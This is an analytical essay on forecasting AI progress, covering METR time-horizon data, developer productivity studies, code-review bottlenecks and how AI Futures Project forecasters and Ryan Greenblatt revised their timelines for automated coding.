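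Hamilton suggests that people are better than AI systems at correcting their errors. In METR's data, people complete about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that take 12 hours. If their failure rate were constant over the course of a task, they would complete only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks.

However, a falling failure rate can also come from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent's failure rate never changes during a task, but half the tasks have a half-life of 20 minutes and the other half have one of 20 hours. The 50% horizon for the whole set is 87 minutes. With a single constant rate, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, but here it is 14 because the agent often fails the hard tasks early. At ten hours the agent still succeeds 35% of the time, while a single rate would imply less than 1%. Almost all of those successes are on the easy tasks,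 so the agent only appears to become more reliable as it goes on.

In METR's results, GPT-5 always passed some tasks of a given length and always failed others, which shows that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. An 80% horizon therefore depends on whether it refers to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to one drawn at random. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which this choice shifts the horizon by about a factor of ten. The horizon is shorter for a randomly drawn task because that task may be unusually hard.

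Zhao shows that a curve like Opus 4.5's could come entirely from tasks with constant failure rates, and proposes using repeated runs to test this explanation. If an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, it should succeed on both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds on a single run of a two-hour task. It should succeed on both runs less often than that if the failure rate falls during a task, and more often if the rate rises.

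In METR's data, no model's results clearly suggested a failure rate that falls as an agent works. The results for all five leading models in the original data release suggested a rising rate. The newer release is less clear, since the finding disappears for tasks that METR timed with actual people. Zhao's method also assumes that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm. AI tools did much of the mathematics. Even a rising rate might only mean that longer tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest. Still, the results weaken the hopeful reading of Hamilton's curve, in which agents get safer the longer they work.

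The time horizon at very high reliability is even harder to estimate. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, each doing better on seven models, but Ord calculates that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. A forecaster therefore can't get the 99% horizon from the 50% horizon.

### Recovering from errors

Agents can make many mistakes and still finish long tasks if they repair most of them. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake with probability *e* in each minute of human work and quickly repairs a share *r* of its mistakes. Only the unrepaired ones ruin the task, so the 50% horizon is about

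$$H=\frac{\ln 2}{e(1-r)}$$

If *e* halves every year and *r* stays the same, the horizon doubles every year. If *r* also rises, the horizon can grow faster than exponentially, meaning its growth rate increases.

| Year | Mistakes per minute | Share repaired | Horizon | Horizon if the share stays at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 5.8 hours | 4.6 hours |
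| 2 | 0.25% | 70% | 15 hours | 9.2 hours |
| 3 | 0.125% | 80% | 46 hours | 18 hours |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 90% | 185 hours | 37 hours |

In this example, the horizon grows 2.5-fold in the first year and fourfold in the last. A year later, the agent would repair every mistake and its horizon would be infinite, so the formula no longer applies by that point.

The acceleration depends on the repaired share rising in equal steps towards 100%. If the unrepaired share instead shrank by the same fraction each year, the horizon would grow faster than before but still exponentially. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as an email already sent to a customer. These limit how high *r* can go, and once the agent reaches that limit, growth returns to the original rate.

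The direct evidence that agents now recover better from mistakes is mostly qualitative. METR's researchers read dozens of transcripts and saw that a newer model adapted to its mistakes, while an older one tended to repeat actions that had already failed. They also saw agents struggle without clear feedback. If better recovery speeds up progress, it should do so first in software, where failed tests reveal mistakes. It may do little for tasks that lack such feedback, such as planning a wedding.

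Hamilton found no correlation between the size of a model and its *k*. Larger models could still be better at recovering from mistakes, because an agent that promptly repaired 90% of its mistakes would still leave the rest unrepaired at a constant rate, giving it a *k* of 1. For the same reason, a constant rate is weaker evidence of poor recovery than Ord first suggested.

People can also catch the mistakes that an agent misses. If a task takes a person *T* hours, checking the agent's work takes *c* hours and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, then delegating the task takes the person

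$$c+(1-p)T$$

hours on average, assuming that the check finds every failure and the person then starts again. A two-hour task with a 50% chance of success takes 75 minutes of the person's time if checking takes 15 minutes. If checking takes an hour, delegating saves nothing. A 50% horizon can therefore be quite useful for work that is easy to check and useless for work that isn't.

### Bottlenecks

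Even a perfectly reliable system speeds up only the parts of a job that it can do. If AI makes a share *f* of the job *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Suppose AI does 60% of a job four times faster. That part now takes 15% of the job's original time, the other 40% takes as long as before, and the whole job is about 1.8 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the job would be only 2.5 times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

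If AI does 60% of a job four times as fast as a person, the overall speed-up is 1.8. Doubling AI's speed on that 60% raises the overall speed-up to 2.1, while extending AI to 80% of the job at the original speed raises it to 2.5. A new record on a task AI already does well can therefore be worth less than a modest success on a part of the job that people still do.

AI can also create work. If checking and correcting its output adds 20% of the job's original time, the speed-up in the first example falls from 1.8 to 1.3, and if it adds 45%, the speed-up disappears.

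### METR's productivity studies

METR ran the best-known experiment on whether AI saves programmers time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers did 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They described each task and forecast how long it would take, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

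| Source of estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, forecast | −24% |
| Developers, estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

All the forecasts predicted a speed-up, but the study measured a 19% slowdown. The developers still thought afterwards that AI had saved them time, which is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own productivity. The study had 16 developers and its confidence interval nearly reaches zero, so it is better evidence against the large speed-up that experts expected than for a slowdown of exactly 19%.

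The result doesn't necessarily contradict Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour, because METR times its tasks with people who are new to the project, while these developers knew their code extremely well. Their projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might have caused the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They don't claim that the result applies to other developers or later models.

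METR began a second study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The results, published in February (METR 2026), suggest that AI had become more helpful. Ten developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of the change.

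One problem with METR's experiment was that the people who benefited most from AI avoided it. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task took.

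Suppose AI halves the time for tasks that make up 40% of a developer's work and saves 5% on the rest, for an overall saving of 23%. If the developer keeps three quarters of the tasks in the first group out of the experiment, it will measure a saving of only 11%. Because of this effect, METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, reports METR's overall estimate as a speed-up of about 6% and gets about 20% under assumptions chosen to lean high.

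Surveys avoid this selection problem but reintroduce the problem from the first trial. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. March 2025 falls within the period when METR measured a slowdown. Value can rise without speed, since AI may let someone do work they would otherwise have skipped. But METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group, and METR suspects the high estimates are overstated.

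### More code, fewer extra releases

Company records cover far more work than an experiment can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. Productivity was measured as merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

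Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate was a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

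The extra pull requests seem to be substantive work. Their median size rose from 35 lines to 61, and features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. But the gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, which is again not clearly different from zero. The smaller gain in older repositories is consistent with METR's first trial, which used large, mature projects.

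Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer handled twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. Developers later reversed changes at about the same rate as before, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, but this measure misses many defects. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites less reassuring data from the analytics company Faros AI. Across 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output.

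Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the extra code further in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They took more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub who had adopted AI tools and matched each with a similarly active user from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the cumulative effect of adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. A commit is a small saved change to the code.

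| Measure | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at every stage between writing code and releasing a finished version. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, stages where people still have to do the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra code would be worthless without extra human work. In a simplified one-stage version of their model that weights code and human effort equally, tripling the code while human effort stays fixed raises output by 24%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

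The study also covered new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new applications rose, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. Either the additional applications are poor, or people take time to find and adopt them, and the data don't show which. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses, where the benefits could be larger. It also isn't randomised, although the developers' activity showed no unusual trend before they adopted the tools.

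### Patel's remark

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that models are becoming impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but useful only at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. He thinks models lack the ability to learn on the job. One of his examples is a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A company could train a model to do that, but it wouldn't be worth building one training process for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task.

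Patel uses revenue as a measure of usefulness, arguing that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on models that matched human knowledge workers. By that measure, the 2025 results counted against his view. The AI Digest respondents were about right on benchmarks, but AI companies' revenue was nearly double their forecast, so models exceeded expectations for usefulness but not for impressiveness. Patel also puts revenue four orders of magnitude below what it would be at human level, but revenue at the end of the year, $30.4 billion, was closer to three orders of magnitude below knowledge workers' total wages, which he puts in the tens of trillions.

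However, revenue can grow much faster than the work customers get done. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The spending may still have been sensible, because if a developer costs $15,000 a month, $856 is less than 6% of that, and the tools pay for themselves if they make the developer's work 6% more valuable. Small gains in usefulness can therefore support very large increases in revenue as long as AI is cheap compared with salaries.

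The productivity studies support Patel better. Experts expected AI to cut completion times by almost 40% in METR's first trial, and it didn't cut them at all. A year later, tools that produced 17 times as much code led to 30% more releases. But these studies show only that usefulness lags behind what models can do in tests. Showing that it also follows the long-timeline schedule would require comparing the results with output forecasts that people with long timelines made beforehand, and the studies contain none.

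The findings also cast some doubt on Patel's explanation. Patel dismisses the idea that new technology simply takes time to spread, arguing that companies put skilled new employees to work quickly and should find AI even easier to adopt. A study by He and colleagues found that the gain from AI kept growing for at least nine months after a developer began using it, which suggests that people need time to learn how to use it. But models also improved over those months, and the study couldn't separate the two effects. Better models could remove the bottleneck in code review, as Patel would expect, but they wouldn't necessarily help a new application find users.

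### Which forecasts a benchmark surprise should move

Suppose a model scores far above forecast on a coding benchmark and the result holds up. How much this should change the forecast for another outcome depends on how much work that outcome requires that the benchmark doesn't measure.

| Forecast | Suggested revision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on similar tests and the 50% time horizon for software | Large | The tasks are alike and have automatic checks |
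| Amount of code that developers produce | Moderate to large | AI does most of the added work |
| Coding uplift | Moderate | Developers still specify, check and correct the work |
| 99% time horizon | Small | Curves that agree at 50% differ about twentyfold at 99% |
| Software releases and use | Small | Review, release and finding users all limit the gain |
| Automation of whole jobs outside software | Very small | Checks are scarce and much of the work is learned on the job |

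Demirer and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of the size of one of these revisions. Commits rose 2.8-fold and releases 1.3-fold, so on a logarithmic scale releases rose about a quarter as much as commits. If a benchmark surprise leads a forecaster to double their forecast for commits, they should raise their forecast for releases by about 20%. That ratio is based on tools in use up to early 2026 and will change if AI takes over more of the later stages.

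A surprise at one of those later stages should count for much more. If AI does 90% of a job 20 times faster, the whole job is about 7 times faster, but if it does all of the job at that speed, the whole job is 20 times faster. Forecasters should therefore keep some probability on a sudden rise in finished output, even if another coding record barely changes their forecasts. They would have good reason to revise those forecasts if companies stopped using human reviewers and didn't see more defects. The fall in human review at He and colleagues' company isn't yet such evidence, because its reviewers may have had too much to read.

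## Turning surprises into revised dates

A forecaster who knows which forecasts a surprise should change must still decide how many months to move them. The most direct method is to write a detailed schedule of predicted events, measure how fast they happen relative to the schedule, and stretch or compress the rest of it to match.

### The pace multiplier

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published such a schedule, AI 2027, in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional company that automates its coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, was the lead author, and Eli Lifland was a co-author.

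The pace multiplier is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation is an easy example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI got there in October, after about six months, so on this metric the pace was roughly a third. A forecaster who expects the same pace to continue can redate any later event:

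$$\text{new date}=\text{start}+\frac{\text{scenario date}-\text{start}}{\text{pace}}$$

The Project applies this formula to the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. It counts 1.75 years from April 2025 to January 2027. At a pace of 75%, that becomes 2.33 years, which moves the Automated Coder to around the start of August 2027.

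In their February 2026 grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, which moves the date to December 2027. That average covers very different results. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, up from 72%, but the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI's later audit suggests that 85% was slightly more than an honest model could have scored. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule.

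The measured pace of progress depends heavily on the baseline, as two of the metrics show. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the Project's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the Project's published curve, which contained an error. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was well behind the forecast, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the scenario's start. The shortfall therefore came largely from a wrong starting level, but it appears in the multiplier as slow progress.

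The method of averaging also matters. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so averaging all the predictions together gives that category almost half the weight. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category first.

| Method of averaging | Pace | Implied date for the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest figure | 58% | April 2028 |
| By category, highest figure | 66% | November 2027 |
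| By prediction, mean | 75% | August 2027 |
| By prediction, median | 84% | May 2027 |

The same 15 results give dates eleven months apart. The choice of scenario date adds a little more variation. A forecaster who assumes a 65% pace and counts to March 2027, when the trajectories used for the time-horizon comparison reach full coding automation, gets March 2028 instead of December 2027.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, which implies a date between March and October 2027. Some of the increase from its earlier estimate may come from a change in which predictions it graded. It had dropped those for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the badly missed one for SWE-bench Verified, and those for computing power in late 2025. The scenario's largest error in the August grading was on how much attention the public pays to AI.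 Including that prediction is fair when grading the scenario as a whole, but public attention has little bearing on when AI can write software.

#### Slower than the scenario, faster than the forecast

Progress can be slower than the scenario and still faster than its authors expected. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. Putting 2030 into the formula gives an expected pace of a little over a third, so a pace of 65% was good evidence for an earlier date than Lifland's own.

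The formula also assumes the pace stays constant. At 65%, the scenario's year of rapid progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and allowing for this moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Three ways to date an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's main forecasts come from a more detailed simulation, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The simulation's central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by software efficiency. If a company trains a model with three times as much computing power as its last one, using methods that need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown sixfold.

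The simulation depends on estimates of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires and when a leading company will have it. The Project now uses three trends to estimate the compute requirement. When a company will reach it depends on spending, staff, and how much AI itself speeds up research.

#### Time horizon

The original method extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon to the length the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder would need. The result depends heavily on whether each doubling takes as long as the last. Suppose the horizon is one hour, the requirement is one working year (2,000 hours), and the next doubling will take four months. The horizon must then double 11 times to meet the requirement.

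| Length of each doubling | Time to reach one working year |
|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 74 months |
| Always four months | 44 months |
| 10% shorter than the last | 27 months |

In the bottom row, all the later doublings add up to a finite time, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The Project thinks something like this must happen eventually, because a system that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show when the doublings start to get shorter. Switching to steady doublings, with Kokotajlo's other settings from December 2025 unchanged, moved the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034.

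Thomas Kwa of METR criticises this sensitivity in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He reports that changing only the setting for how doublings speed up or slow down can move the date from 2028 to 2049, and he doubts that anyone can define time horizons well enough to estimate that setting precisely.

#### Coding uplift

The Project's preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

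$$\text{months}=d\times\log_2\frac{U_{\text{target}}-1}{U_{\text{now}}-1}$$

where *d* is the doubling time of (uplift − 1) in months. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Uplift would be 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty, and would reach 20 in May 2028.

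| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Target | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 32 | 17 | January 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |

The target matters least. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full simulation's figure, adds less than four months. Kokotajlo uses the lower figure because an Automated Coder can do some tasks less efficiently than people. The starting value matters most when it is near 1, because the excess over 1 must double almost five more times from a start of 1.04 than from a start of 2. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as close to a lower bound, based on METR's second productivity study. The value of 4 comes from an Anthropic staff survey.

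The 3.5-month doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. But Mythos was unusually capable for its date. On Anthropic's long-term trend, a model that good would have arrived about a year after Sonnet 4.5, and spreading the same growth over that year gives 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both think the doubling time is longer.

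These surveys are weak evidence. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. METR's first trial also found that developers misjudge their own speed-up. The Project replies that a constant bias wouldn't affect the trend. That is true if staff always report, say, twice the real benefit, because doubling both benefits leaves their ratio unchanged. But the trend could still be distorted if people became more enthusiastic over those seven months, or if the two groups of staff differed.

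One reader of the August update raised the more basic objection that a team may work 20 times faster with AI and still produce nothing without its people, if they do some small part that AI can't. The milestone requires AI alone to be worth more than people alone, and a mixed team's speed-up doesn't prove that, however large it is. The full simulation avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually do every coding task. The share of tasks AI automates follows an S-shaped curve that would level off at 105%, a number Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary.

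#### Revenue

The third method relates the leading AI company's annualised revenue to capability. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a gain of that size takes about a year at the current rate. The forecaster extends this relationship and guesses how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have.

If the company earns $50 billion a year now and the milestone corresponds to $1 trillion, revenue has to grow twentyfold. That takes 16 months if revenue grows tenfold each year and 20 months if it grows sixfold. The Project expects growth to slow and uses a rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year. It acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. Revenue can also grow much faster than the amount of work customers get done, as it did at the company that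 He and colleagues studied.

Each forecaster combines the three methods, giving the most weight to uplift. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, but there is less doubt about what level an Automated Coder would need.

### How Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their dates

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives both forecasters' past median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

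| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In July 2022 Lifland brought his median forward by ten years, about a quarter of the time he had thought remained, because he and the forecasting crowd had badly underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU in Steinhardt's contest. In 2025 both men moved their dates later. Lifland did so in July because of corrections to the Project's model and METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down.

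#### December 2025

The AI Futures Model, released that December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the Project's April model did. Very little of the change came from new results. With Lifland's settings, the five-year difference breaks down as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Updated estimates of time-horizon growth and other settings | 1 year |
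| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the revision came from an observed result, the slower-than-expected growth of the 80% time horizon. The method used only the 80% figure, so Claude Opus 4.5's strong 50% horizon had no effect. Much of the largest part came from correcting mistakes. The older model had not accounted for ideas becoming harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated the help from early AI systems.

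Kokotajlo also wrote down what would change his mind. He would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends kept up their pace or revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and lengthen them if revenue only doubled. He thought it more likely than not that progress would slow within a year or two, because companies could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly.

#### April and August 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. As of April, new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three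 years to one.

Steady doublings from a one-hour horizon show roughly how much each of Kokotajlo's changes matters.

| Doubling time | Months to a three-year horizon | Months to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 69 | 60 |
| 4 months | 50 | 44 |

Most of the 25-month difference between the extremes comes from the faster doubling. Lowering the requirement takes off another six to nine months. His actual forecast changed by less, about 18 months, because the simulation includes other factors.

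Both men also brought forward their AGI medians by about a year and a half. That is a strong conclusion to draw mainly from progress in coding, because surprises on different tasks may be only loosely linked. In the Project's model, it follows because automated coding speeds up the research that produces every other ability. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) asked whether this meant an even chance that by July 2029 AI would match expert mechanical engineers at designing machines with hundreds of parts, and was told that it did. A forecaster who doubts that faster AI research would quickly fix weaknesses in areas like mechanical design has reason to move the AGI date less than the coding date.

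The August update moved the dates slightly earlier, but it changed the method more. It added uplift and revenue. It also accounted for the time needed to retrain models with improved software, which made very rapid progress after the Automated Coder less likely. Kokotajlo adopted the combined result of the three methods, moved it one month earlier because of the pace multiplier, and became slightly more confident. These changes came before METR published its November measurements.

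### Greenblatt's two revisions

Ryan Greenblatt revised his forecast twice within a year, in opposite directions. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. After GPT-5 came out that August, he lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

Greenblatt did so even though progress had sped up. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. But he had thought that much larger training runs might already have produced a horizon of eight hours, and GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Some of his earlier 25% probability had depended on such a jump.

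He reasoned from an intermediate milestone, 80% success on tasks that take a person a month. At the 170-day doubling time he now expected, this was four years away. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require doublings every 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance. He expected automating research engineering to take more than a year after that milestone, and automating the rest of AI research to take up to another year and a half. The 2033 forecast fell by only five points, because a fairly steady trend also made it less likely that progress would soon level off.

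In early 2026 he nearly doubled his 15% probability for the end of 2028. Redwood Research gives the new figure as just under 30%, or perhaps 26% if full automation means that losing every human researcher would slow the work by only about 5%. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 did too. He wrote that one good model would not have changed his forecast much, since some releases are bound to be larger jumps than others. He had also seen AI complete huge software projects whose results were easy to check, and he expected companies to use far more computing power for training in 2026. He had thought progress would be slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be faster. He kept the probability below a third partly because of the models' poor judgment.

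The two revisions almost cancel out in terms of odds, so he ended up close to his original estimate with a year less to go. Lowering the probability from 25% to 15% implies evidence that is about half as likely if automation comes by the end of 2028 as if it doesn't, and raising it from 15% to 26% implies evidence that is about twice as likely if it does.

The new numbers weren't very stable either. Commenting on the Project's April update, Greenblatt gave a median of early 2031 for full automation of AI research. He then looked at his numbers more closely, moved towards slightly longer timelines, and withdrew his description of how his views compared with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's.

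Another reader asked how the trend could justify so large a change. At the current doubling time, the month-long milestone would arrive in February 2029, only about six months earlier than Greenblatt had estimated after GPT-5, yet his median had moved by two years. He replied that he now expected faster progress, more acceleration from AI helping with research, and doubling times that would start shortening sooner. About a quarter of the revision therefore came from the measured trend, and the rest came from changed assumptions about future progress.

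80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a post by Greenblatt whose title states that he would radically shorten his timelines if Mythos really made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. The fourfold figure comes from the staff survey, and Kokotajlo had already given it some weight.

### Counting one result twice

An unexpectedly good result can bring a forecast date closer, either because AI is further along than the forecaster thought or because it is improving faster. Suppose uplift was 1.5 a year ago and the forecaster expected the excess over 1 to double every six months, reaching an uplift of 3 today. A new study measures 5.

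| Reading of the result | Doubling time from now on | Months until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast, uplift of 3 | 6 months | 19 |
| A one-time jump to 5 | 6 months | 13 |
| A lasting increase in speed | 4 months | 9 |

If progress has really sped up and the change will last, a forecaster can reasonably revise both the level and the doubling time. If the jump came from a single new training method, revising the doubling time as well counts the same result twice. Greenblatt faced this choice in 2025, when the faster growth in time horizons was also consistent with a one-time gain from OpenAI's o3 followed by a return to the usual rate. More data points after the jump are the best way to tell which happened, and until then it makes sense to choose a figure between 9 and 13 months.

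Forecasters can also double count the speedup from AI's help with AI research. A better model is closer to the milestone and speeds up the remaining work, but Greenblatt's forecasts already assumed that progress would accelerate as AI became more capable. He cautions against adding that acceleration again, because reaching a given level sooner only means that the acceleration he assumed starts sooner.

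Opus 4.6 affected Kokotajlo's April forecast in three ways. It raised the latest point on the trend, helped shorten the estimated doubling time, and led him to lower the required horizon. He could justify the last change with separate evidence that models with a given horizon were more useful than he had assumed. But if he was impressed mainly because the model could do longer tasks, the horizon data already reflected that.

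### Agreement between methods

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and took it as a reason for slightly more confidence. How much it should add depends on whether the methods could have been wrong separately. If each of *n* estimates has a standard error of $\sigma$ and their errors correlate at $\rho$, the standard error of their average is

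$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

If each method is typically off by 18 months, averaging three methods with independent errors would reduce the typical error to about 10 months. If the errors had a correlation of 0.7, the average would still be off by about 16 months.

The AI Futures Project's three methods all use the same forecast of effective compute, so an unexpected shortage of chips would delay all three dates. The same people also chose the settings for each method. The Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing. Lifland did look at the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift settings. The pace multiplier isn't a fully separate fourth method, because the grading of AI 2027 includes uplift and revenue.

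Kwa's simpler model is a somewhat better check. It has 8 settings instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons at all. Software efficiency grows fivefold a year at the start of 2026 and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. The share *f* of research tasks that AI can do follows

$$f=\frac{1}{1+(E_{50}/E)^v}$$

where *E* is effective compute, $E_{50}$ is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation spreads. With a middle value for *v*, going from half the tasks to 99% of them requires about 500,000 times as much effective compute, which takes a little over five years at a constant 13-fold a year. Kwa also allows for slower growth in computing power and for AI's help with research, and his median for 99% automation is 2032.

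That is a much more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, so the later date doesn't contradict the Project's. Kwa also made several deliberately cautious assumptions, such as that AI never automates the last tasks completely. But he took many of his settings from other forecasting models and from asking around, and spent about 15 hours on the work. His result is useful evidence that the conclusion holds without the time-horizon trend, but weaker evidence that the shared estimates of software progress are right.

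### Skewed distributions

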